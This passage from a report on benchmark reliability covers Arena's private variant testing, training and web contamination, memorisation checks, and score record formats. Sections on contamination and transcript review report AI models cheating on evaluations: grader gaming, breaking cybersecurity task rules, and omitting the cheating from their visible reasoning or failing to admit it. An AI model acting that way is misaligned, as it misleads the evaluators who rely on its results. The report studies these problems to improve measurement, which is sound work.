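Private testing also gives developers data. A company that serves its own model receives every prompt users send to that model, while a company whose model ran on another company's servers could request only 20% of its models' data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. OpenAI's and Google's most frequently shown models each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

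Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. Of the prompts in the researchers' December 2024 data, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test whether training on such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, about 26 percentage points, as a relative gain of 112%.

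Scores on MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% without Arena data to 65.9% with the most, so the training improved the model on Arena's kind of prompt but not on general knowledge. The experiment doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself, where people vote. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard results and Arena's rankings, but the correlation could be weaker for a model trained on Arena's prompts.

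Developers also depended on Arena to keep showing their models. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found another 205 that it had almost stopped showing without saying so. Proprietary models were somewhat less likely to disappear from battles than open ones. Fewer battles weaken the links between old and new models and make the ratings less reliable as anchors.

### Arena's reply and the researchers' answer

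LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the criticism but disputes the size of the effect. It calculates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the simple calculation above, and that the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

The accompanying *Feedback on Figure 7* criticises the simulation for drawing ratings from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, when Arena calculates them from battles using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. It also objects that the simulation mixes lucky results with real differences between variants, and argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help companies find their best variant. LMArena's 11 points measure only the effect of luck, because its own simulation used identical submissions. Singh and colleagues'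 larger estimates also include real differences, so the two sides are partly measuring different things.

LMArena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It argues that any developer could submit as many private variants as Arena had room for, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. It says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear.

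Willison (2025) objects in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that Arena's early replies avoided the main issue. Arena pointed out that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. That rule doesn't prevent selection if the company chooses what to release after seeing the scores. Willison wants each top entry to state how many variants the company tested and how the others scored.

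Singh and colleagues kept their main findings when they presented the paper at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, later in 2025. The conference abstract no longer names Meta, but it adds that the company that tested 27 private variants then released one model, which ranked second. The full paper also appears to answer two of LMArena's complaints. It describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley–Terry model, and it gives the confidence intervals that LMArena had accused the researchers of omitting from the Aya experiments.

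### Arena's present rules

Arena still lets developers test multiple model variants privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets no limit on the number of variants beyond what Arena's system can handle. A private test continues until the model has enough votes for a stable rating (at least 1,000) or the developer withdraws it. Arena shares the result only with the developer and then removes the model from the site.

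In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The label applies to models that a company tested anonymously before releasing them, and it stays until enough people have voted after the release. Arena had originally proposed a label that would last for 2,000 new votes and apply only when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel. The current rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify the number of votes required.

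If the old votes still count, new votes dilute the bias without removing it. With 1,000 selected votes that overstate the rating by 22 points and 2,000 new ones, the combined rating would still be about 7 points too high. Using only the new votes would solve this, and Arena can do that. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

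Arena now requires developers that want a rating at launch through early access to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The need for this rule became clear with Llama 4. Willison recorded at the time that Arena complained Meta hadn't made clear that its high-ranking entry was a version customised for human preference.

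Public models face a stricter rule than private ones. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score, so a company can't withdraw a disappointing result. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to ban withdrawals for private variants too, cap their number and publish all their scores. Arena has not adopted these proposals, although it now keeps a public list of retired models.

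Arena also does business with the companies it ranks. According to its *FAQ*, it earns money by selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses. This is a reason to make the number of private variants public, though it doesn't show that Arena's ratings are biased. Without that number, an analyst who copies a rating can't calculate how much selection may have inflated it.

### Checks on submitted results

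Some leaderboards ask submitters for evidence. Terminal-Bench, for example, reviews complete transcripts, so inventing a score would require faking hundreds of consistent ones. Its standard time and resource limits also rule out some favourable set-ups, and reviewing the transcripts can reveal others, such as an agent that looks up the answers.

But the record covers only the attempts that the submitter uploads. A team could run the full set of attempts four times and submit the best set, and every transcript would be real. If chance variation gives each set's average a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of four will be about 1.5 points too high. The expense discourages this, but a large developer could afford it.

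Tuning a scaffold to the benchmark is a more serious problem. A team can try 20 versions of a scaffold on the same public tasks and submit the one that does best. Part of that version's advantage will come from fitting those particular tasks. If the leaderboard's operator reruns the submission on the same tasks, it will lose any benefit from a lucky first run but keep the benefit of this fit, which only new tasks would reveal.

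An operator can reduce selection by requiring teams to register before running the test and by publishing every registered result, as Arena does for public models. Teams could still practise privately if the tasks are public. Hiding the tasks and limiting the number of attempts would leave them much less to select from.

The organisation that merges the scores also introduces selection if it keeps only each model's highest score, which favours models with many entries. Suppose a model's scores vary between scaffolds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of nine scaffolds will score about 4.5 points above the model's average, and the best of two about 1.7 points above. A model submitted by nine teams therefore gains almost 3 points over an equally capable model submitted by two.

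### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. It might test a model on ten and publish only the four on which the model looks strongest. An outsider who reruns those four will get the same scores, so replication won't expose the selection.

The effect on a capability index can still be large. Suppose each of the ten benchmarks alone would give an estimate of the model's capability, and these estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 5 index points. The best four will be too high by an average of 0.89 standard deviations. Four scores are enough for a model to be included in the Epoch Capabilities Index. With equal weights, these four would overstate the model's capability by about 4.5 points, or nearly four months of progress at the recent rate.

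Outside results reduce this error if the evaluator chose the benchmarks without knowing how the model would do. Adding four such scores of equal weight would halve the overstatement to about 2.2 points. Leaderboards that only repeat developers' announcements wouldn't help, because they would leave out the same six benchmarks.

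## Whether the score reflects ability: contamination and exploitable tests

A score can overstate what a model can do even when the developer gives the standard test to the right model and publishes every result. The model may have learned the answers in training, found them online during the test, or passed by exploiting a flaw in the task or the grader.

Training contamination is hard to avoid because public benchmarks spread across the web, and developers train on web text. A model can also learn the answers from the material the questions were drawn from. SWE-bench's problems, for example, come from real repairs to public software, so a model trained on a project's history may have learned the repair without having seen the benchmark.

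Agents with web access can find answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of severity: a search may return links to the benchmark's files, a page with the question but not the answer, or a page with both.

A model can exploit a flaw in a test without a leaked answer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use the term "grader gaming" for solutions that score highly without doing the intended task.

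The testing software can also leak answers, for instance by including them in the prompt. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) audited nine benchmarks on Princeton's HAL leaderboard and confirmed leaks of this kind in four, one of them only in an older version. They could not rule out training contamination, web retrieval or software leaks for any of the nine. Their rules treat missing evidence as "unknown", so this result mainly reflects how little evidence was available and doesn't mean all nine sets of scores are inflated.

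### Why one correction doesn't fit every model

Suppose a model would answer a share p of the questions through its own ability, and leaks give it the answers to a share c, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its recorded score is

$$p_{\text{recorded}} = p + c\,(1-p)$$

If 10% of the answers leak, a model that would otherwise score 40% gets 46%, and one that would otherwise score 80% gets 82%. These are gains of 0.25 and 0.13 in log-odds. If each index point corresponds to 0.1 in log-odds, the weaker model gains 2.5 index points and the stronger one gains 1.3.

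The leaked share also depends on the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A model with a cutoff before the benchmark's publication can't have learned the published answers. Suppose an old and a new model would both score 60% on ability alone, but the new one has learned 20% of the answers. The new model then scores 68%, which looks like a gain of 3.5 index points, or three months of progress at the recent rate. A merged dataset that relies on old public benchmarks may therefore show faster progress than occurred.

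*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) shows how much models can differ in this respect. BrowseComp, an older benchmark, asks agents to find obscure facts on the web, but models can answer many of its questions from memory. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. LiveBrowseComp has 335 new questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before its construction, and every model scored below 2% on them without tools. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones. All 11 models did worse on the new questions even with web search, as these four examples show:

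| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 points |

The average drop across the 11 models is 28.6 points. Subtracting that average from every BrowseComp score would still leave GLM 5.1 about 17 points ahead of DeepSeek v3.2, but GLM 5.1 scores 4 points lower than DeepSeek v3.2 on the new questions. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because a model can learn a fact from other training data without having seen the question. In both cases, the old score overstates the model's ability to search.

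Web contamination also varies between agents. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answer for about 3% of questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

Cheating rates are also hard to predict. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules of cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's news report *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so an analyst can't use the model's other scores to estimate how much to correct for cheating.

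Web contamination and exploits can create a source offset, because one evaluator may block websites or reject suspicious passes while the other doesn't. Training contamination, by contrast, inflates in-house and leaderboard scores alike.

### What each check needs

Most checks for these problems don't require the training data, so an outsider can run them:

| Check | What it needs | Can an outsider do it? |
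|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | The training data | Only if the developer publishes the data |
| Memorisation test | Access to the model, and the reference answers | Yes |
| Parallel questions | Access to the model, and new questions of equal difficulty | Yes |
| Questions dated after the cutoff | A reliable cutoff date and recent material | Yes, if the developer states the cutoff |
| Private held-out set | Unpublished questions and secure access to the model | Only the holder of the set |
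| Reading transcripts | Full records of the test runs | Yes, if it ran the test or can get the records |

### Searching the training data

A text-overlap search checks the training data for the benchmark's questions and answers. It can miss translations and paraphrases, and a match doesn't show how much the overlap raised the score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, illustrates the second problem. Anthropic searched the model's training data for CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs it looked for. It then rewrote 100 items to change the correct answer while keeping the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro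 all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals.

Anthropic concluded that contamination probably contributed little to the CharXiv score. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but 100 items are too few to rule out a gain of a few points from contamination, and the rewritten questions may have been slightly easier.

Anthropic found that its training data contained a large fraction of the images in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that draws on university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Few questions could be rewritten at equal difficulty, and testing only the charts and figures would have biased the results. Anthropic therefore left MMMU-Pro out of the system card.

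This was a reasonable decision, but it creates an imbalance in a merged dataset. Other developers' MMMU-Pro scores stay in, even if the same exams and textbooks inflated them. An outsider can't tell which scores are affected, because only the developers can search their training data.

### Memorisation and the end of SWE-bench Verified at OpenAI

A memorisation test tries to get a model to reproduce details it would be unlikely to know without having seen the answer. OpenAI ran such a test on its own and competitors' models in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). For each SWE-bench Verified problem, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while another model judged how much new information they revealed.

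All three models reproduced the reference fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 could have given away the answer through its hints, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases. The published account doesn't give the share of problems each model remembered, so an analyst can't use it to correct the models' scores.

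OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, selecting those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138: 35.5% had tests that required specific implementation details and would reject many correct fixes, 18.8% had tests that checked for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI selected difficult problems.

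These faults make memorisation more useful, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet requirements missing from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included an option from a later release of the software, and the hidden tests required that option. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had been exposed to it during training, and stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

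Anthropic was still using the benchmark two months later, but checked whether memorisation explained Mythos Preview's lead over earlier Claude models. A Claude-based auditor compared every repair with the reference solution and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorised it. The auditor looked for signs such as copied comments and code reproduced word for word where other solutions existed. It had instructions to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule-based check also looked for copied comments.

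If any attempt by any of the models looked memorised, Anthropic removed that problem for all of them and recalculated the scores. It repeated this across the full range of thresholds instead of choosing one. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest lead after filtering |
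|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 points | 9.6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 points | 20.9 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 points | 6.0 points |

Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, though the results became unstable when fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and notes that the model also improved on internal benchmarks that weren't in any training data. But as Anthropic relaxed the filter to let suspicious problems back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder problems.

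The filter could also miss a model that has memorized what a repair must do but writes it differently. OpenAI's audit gives a reason to suspect this. It found about 82 faulty problems, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. At 93.9%, Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82. It may have memorized the hidden requirements or guessed them from the project's conventions, or OpenAI may have judged the problems too harshly. Opus 4.6 failed about 96 problems, so it could have failed all 82. Some of Mythos Preview's 13-point lead may therefore come from problems that no longer test programming ability fairly.

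For BrowseComp, Anthropic ran a simpler check by asking Mythos Preview the questions without tools or extended thinking. It scored 24.0%, but some of the correct answers came from long deductions rather than recall. Counting only short responses lowers the score to 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With tools, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. A difference in what the two models have memorised could easily account for this 3-point gap.

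A memorisation test can also give a false alarm if a capable model guesses well. Yang and colleagues therefore paired SWE-bench Verified tasks with similar non-benchmark repairs from the same projects. They asked each model to name up to three files that the repair would change. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others.

This 10-point gap looks like memorisation, but its 95% interval runs from −3 to +23 points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,900 pairs instead of 100, but the benchmark has only 500 tasks. A second test, of whether the models could reproduce the code itself, was inconclusive because the scoring software failed validation. Outsiders can run such tests but may not be able to measure a small effect.

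### New questions and training cutoffs

Parallel questions, such as the rewritten CharXiv items, test the same skill as the originals but have different answers. If a model does much worse on them and they are equally difficult, memorisation may have raised its original score. LiveBrowseComp checked difficulty by timing people on both sets, which is more convincing than the question writers' judgement. But people and models can find different things difficult, so matching human solve rates don't fully establish that the two sets are equally difficult for models.

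A model can't have trained on published answers to questions written after its training cutoff. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place on 21–22 March, after Mythos Preview's cutoff, so memory of the problems can't explain its score of 97.6%. Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. But the contest has only six problems, and two of the three models that graded the proofs came from Anthropic. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no faults in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions.

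This protection doesn't last, because a model trained in summer 2026 could have read published solutions to the same six problems. A column labelled "USAMO 2026" can therefore include both clean and contaminated scores. An analyst has to compare the date of the test material with each model's cutoff, and developers don't always state one. Yang and colleagues found no documented cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the model can search the web, its cutoff offers no protection once someone posts the answers.

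### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts record what an agent searched for, opened and ran, so they can reveal web contamination and exploits that can't be seen from a total score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether retrieved pages contained the answer. On one medical benchmark, the model found 83% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified and raised no false alarms.

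Tongyi Deep Research retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, a medical benchmark from 2022, and for about 1% of those on MedXpertQA, from 2025. Older questions have had more time to spread across exam-preparation sites and forums.

The effect on the score is less certain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. This figure matches the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on all the questions and its score of 20.8% on those where no search returned suspicious links. But the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, and the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points.

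CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used language models to search them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the models search using a list of known risks for each benchmark and a category for anything unexpected. Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded through confirmed cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench (a set of cybersecurity challenges), 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified (with both kinds of cheating combined), and 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. These are minimum figures because the search may have missed cases.

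The count also depends on how an exploit attempt is defined. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, and people check each case that the AI reviewers find. Its makers released the findings along with 11 borderline cases they decided not to count. AISI counts attempts whether or not they succeed, so its rates can't be compared directly with CAISI's.

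Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, so they still need to read the transcript. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their visible reasoning either. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes.

After finding a suspicious pass, the evaluator has to decide how to score it. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the questions and marks an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from such a source. On Terminal-Bench, runs that exploit a loophole score zero. Counting these passes would overstate ability, but failing them may understate it if the model could have solved the task without the shortcut.

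How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's result. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. According to The Decoder, the model's estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR handled the cheating. Two evaluators could publish results that differ by a factor of 24 from the same transcripts. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

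An outsider can check these decisions only if the transcripts are available. NIST points out that after someone discovered a loophole, SWE-bench's public records let other people assess how it had affected the leaderboard. With only the totals, an analyst would have had to keep all the scores or discard them all.

### How many benchmarks are exploitable

Transcript reviews find exploits after models have used them, but an auditor can look for flaws before any model takes the test. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that does this and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and tests of web browsing, desktop and terminal use. The system found 219 flaws and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

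This measures how vulnerable the benchmarks are, but it is weak evidence of how much existing scores are inflated, because the system was looking for flaws, while a model in an ordinary test usually tries to solve the task. CAISI's low rates on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified suggest that successful exploits were rare in its runs, but the 4.8% rate on its internal benchmark and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol show that evaluators can't assume exploits are rare.

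Wang, Li and colleagues also used the system to repair four of the benchmarks that had no fundamental design faults, alternating between finding exploits and fixing them. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and reached zero on two of the four within three rounds. A merged dataset should treat each repaired version as a separate benchmark, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with the corrected FrontierMath.

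A model can also benefit from lenient tests without deliberately exploiting them. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are broken. The faults bias scores in both directions. Overly strict tests fail correct work, while human reviewers found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that could pass an incomplete repair. An AI-assisted review put the share of tasks with such lenient tests at 4.1%, so the size of this problem is uncertain.

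### Private test sets

A private test set avoids many of these problems. Its questions and answers never appear online, so a model can't memorise them from public text and an agent can't find them with a search engine. OpenAI now argues for more privately written benchmarks and cites its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the work. It acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

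Keeping a test private doesn't prevent exploits, however. The highest cheating rate that CAISI reported was on an internal benchmark. Privacy also means that fewer people can find faults. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its cybersecurity tasks so that no model could solve it, and discovered unusual behaviour when a model's attempts to get around the problem triggered a security alert. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks were public, but only the organisation that holds a private set can audit it.

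Readers must therefore trust the holder to write fair questions, keep them secret and treat all developers equally. That is harder when the holder is a developer testing its own model. But an independent holder usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a proprietary model. The developer could then train on them, even by accident, if its data agreement allows it.

Publishing some of the tasks can make this trust easier to justify. NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset, which lets outsiders look for errors while the rest stays secret. The published tasks are open to contamination, so the holder should report scores on them separately. If the published and secret tasks were equally difficult at the start, a growing gap between their scores would suggest contamination.

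A private set is also less useful as an anchor, because public leaderboards have no scores on its questions and the holder has to run every model itself. If the holder tests several models that also appear on a public leaderboard, unusually large drops on the private set can identify public scores that need a closer look. The holder cannot do this check for a withdrawn model it never tested.

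## What must be recorded with a score

Someone who copies a score from a leaderboard can rarely afford to rerun the test, so they depend on the provenance that the evaluator recorded. Each reason for doubting a score calls for different information:

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Was it the same test? | The exact questions and benchmark version; the prompt, harness and scaffold; token, time and memory limits; the scoring rule |
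| Was it the same model? | The dated snapshot or weights, the effort setting, the provider and interface, and the date of the run |
| Was the reporting complete? | Who ran the test, and how many other runs, variants and benchmarks they tried |
| Does the score reflect ability? | The model's training cutoff, any web access, and full transcripts |
| How much of the score is chance? | The number of questions and runs, and the result for each question |

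### One record, block by block

Every Eval Ever, a format from Batzner and colleagues, stores this kind of information in the same layout whatever the source. Each record covers one run of one model and has up to five blocks: source, model, settings, results and item-level answers. Reuel and colleagues give an example in which Writer, an AI company, tested the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond.

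**Source.** The record lists Writer as the evaluator and its relationship to the model as "third party", so the result isn't self-reported. A rival developer would get the same label as a neutral laboratory, so readers still have to consider who the evaluator is. Another field in this block shows whether the score comes from the contributor's own run or was copied from a paper or leaderboard. The record also gives the date Writer ran the test, 18 April 2026, and its own date, 29 April. If a developer updates a model without renaming it, the date of the run helps identify which snapshot was tested.

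**Model.** The identifier is "moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking", and another entry shows that Writer served the model with SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. Writer therefore seems to have run the model itself, which would rule out a commercial provider limiting requests or ignoring effort settings, but not mistakes in Writer's own set-up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that hosting a model yourself carries a particular risk of serving it in a degraded state.

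The settings block has fields for the temperature, token limit, prompt template and, for agents, the tools and sandbox. An analyst needs the token limit, for example, to tell whether a low score could come from answers that were cut short. Contributors leave out any unknown setting, because filling in a default could lead an analyst to conclude that two tests matched when nobody knows whether they did. A separate entry lists the harness as version 0.3.0 of wasp, Writer's own software. An outsider would need its code to learn how it extracts answers.

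**Results.** The score is 0.843434..., on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. The direction matters because 0.31 would be a good score on a test of toxic output but a poor one on a coding test. The score equals 167 ÷ 198, which is consistent with a single run of the full 198-question benchmark. An average of 16 runs would correspond to a whole number of correct answers only about one time in 16.

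The results block also lists the source of the questions, a copy named "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond". The description of GPQA that Reuel and colleagues attach to the record links to a different collection, from the account "Idavidrein". The two may well contain the same questions, but only comparing the text would confirm it.

**Item-level answers.** An optional companion file contains the prompt, the model's answer, the reference answer and the score for every question. It also contains a hash, which is a code calculated from the text of the question and its reference answer. Identical text always produces the same hash, so an analyst can match questions across sources even if their numbering differs. Batzner and colleagues used hashes to discover that their rerun of a HELM test had used 1,000 different examples.

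The same file can also record where in the reply the harness found the answer, how many tokens the model used and whether the request produced an error. For agents, it can include every tool call, which an analyst needs to look for leaked answers and exploits.

The extra precision that item-level answers give can decide a comparison. Suppose another model answers 159 of the same 198 questions correctly, 4 points below Kimi's 167. With only the totals, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, and the gap could easily be chance. With the individual answers, an analyst can count the questions that only the first model got right, b, and those that only the second got right, c. The standard error is then

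$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where n is the number of questions. If b is 10 and c is 2, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the same 4-point lead is statistically significant.

One record can include results from several benchmarks. For example, a HELM record for GPT-4o has scores on five benchmarks and their mean, 0.634. Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built on top of the format, marks the mean as a summary and leaves it out of its overall averages, which would otherwise count the five scores twice.

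### Why conflicting results stay side by side

The database keeps both of the conflicting MMLU scores that LLaMA 65B received from HELM and lm-evaluation-harness. Their average would match neither result, and deleting one would remove the evidence an analyst needs to correct for the offset between the two sources.

Every run gets a random identifier. If runs were identified by model, benchmark and settings, two runs that differ only in an unrecorded setting would look the same, and one might overwrite the other. For the same reason, the database's checking software warns contributors about likely duplicates but still accepts them.

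Nobody can edit a record once the database has accepted it. To correct a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one gets a link to its replacement. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a short reason, so people can still repeat an analysis that used it.

Batzner and colleagues also describe how they would handle a dispute. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had tested its agent with an outdated harness, the maintainers would keep the leaderboard's record, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new one. They wouldn't decide which of two valid runs is correct. No such dispute had arisen when the paper appeared.

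This policy leaves the analyst to remove duplicates, which can take considerable work. A developer's score may enter the database from the developer's own paper, a rival's paper that quotes it, and a website that collates announcements. The three matching records would look like a test and two successful replications, although only one test took place. About 71% of the database's results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often quote scores from elsewhere. An analyst should check that matching records come from separate runs before treating their agreement as confirmation.

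### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to audit about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The system calculates four signals: whether someone could rerun the test, how fully the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree.

The rerun signal requires only a few fields. An ordinary result must be recorded with the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. A result for an agent must also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even so, 48,698 of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, the evaluation plan and run limits were always missing.

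For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and third parties had reported, developers' records had an average of 0.0% of the basic fields filled in, compared with 16.6% for third parties' records.

These figures describe what reached the database, and evaluators may have published more elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, for example, has a public methodology page, but the software that imports its results collects scores, prices and speeds. A developer may also describe its settings in a report that no program has converted into data. The 96.5% is therefore an upper estimate of how often the settings are unpublished, but a fair measure of how often an analyst who downloads the data would have to search for them by hand.

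Only 1,763 combinations passed the check. Passing doesn't guarantee that a rerun is possible, because the check doesn't require the prompt, provider, random seed or hardware.

The documentation signal makes benchmarks look more poorly documented than the evidence warrants. It scores each benchmark on 28 fields, such as its purpose and known limitations, and the median score is 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. But the information for these fields comes mainly from a separate collection of benchmark cards, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card score 93% and those without score 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so the low median largely reflects the collection's coverage.

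Results came from only one party for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, leaving about 900 pairs with results from more than one. Developer-only results are most common on agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agentic scores depend so much on the scaffold.

### How often the sources disagree

Evaluation Cards flags a disagreement when

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{top of the scale}-\text{bottom of the scale}} > 0.05$$

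On a percentage scale, this means a gap of more than 5 points. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%, a gap of 14.2 points.

Reuel and colleagues give two rates of disagreement between reported scores, with different denominators. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties, 7.2% had a disagreement on at least one metric. A metric group contains the scores for one model on one benchmark using the same metric. Of the 181 metric groups with scores from several organisations, 94 (51.9%) contained a disagreement.

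The most likely explanation is that most of the 900 pairs had no scores on a shared metric. The 7.2% disagreement rate would then count those pairs as if they agreed. It corresponds to about 65 pairs, and the 181 comparable groups can come from at most 181 pairs, so more than a third of the comparable pairs would have disagreed. The 51.9% is a better measure of how often two comparable scores differ, though it rests on only 181 cases.

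Neither figure separates real offsets from chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. Suppose two evaluators each run the same model once, under identical conditions, on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. If inconsistency between runs makes up two thirds of the variance, as in Miller's example, a model that scores around 77% would trigger the flag about one time in six. On a 45-task benchmark such as CORE-Bench Hard, a model that scores around 50% would trigger it about half the time. With 5,000 questions, a gap of 3 points would almost certainly be real, but the system wouldn't flag it.

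The threshold is also the same across the whole scale. At a slope of 0.1, scores of 50% and 56% differ by only 2.4 points of estimated capability but trigger the flag, while scores of 95% and 99% differ by 16.5 points and don't. An analyst planning to build a capability index should compare scores in log-odds and use the standard errors where they exist.

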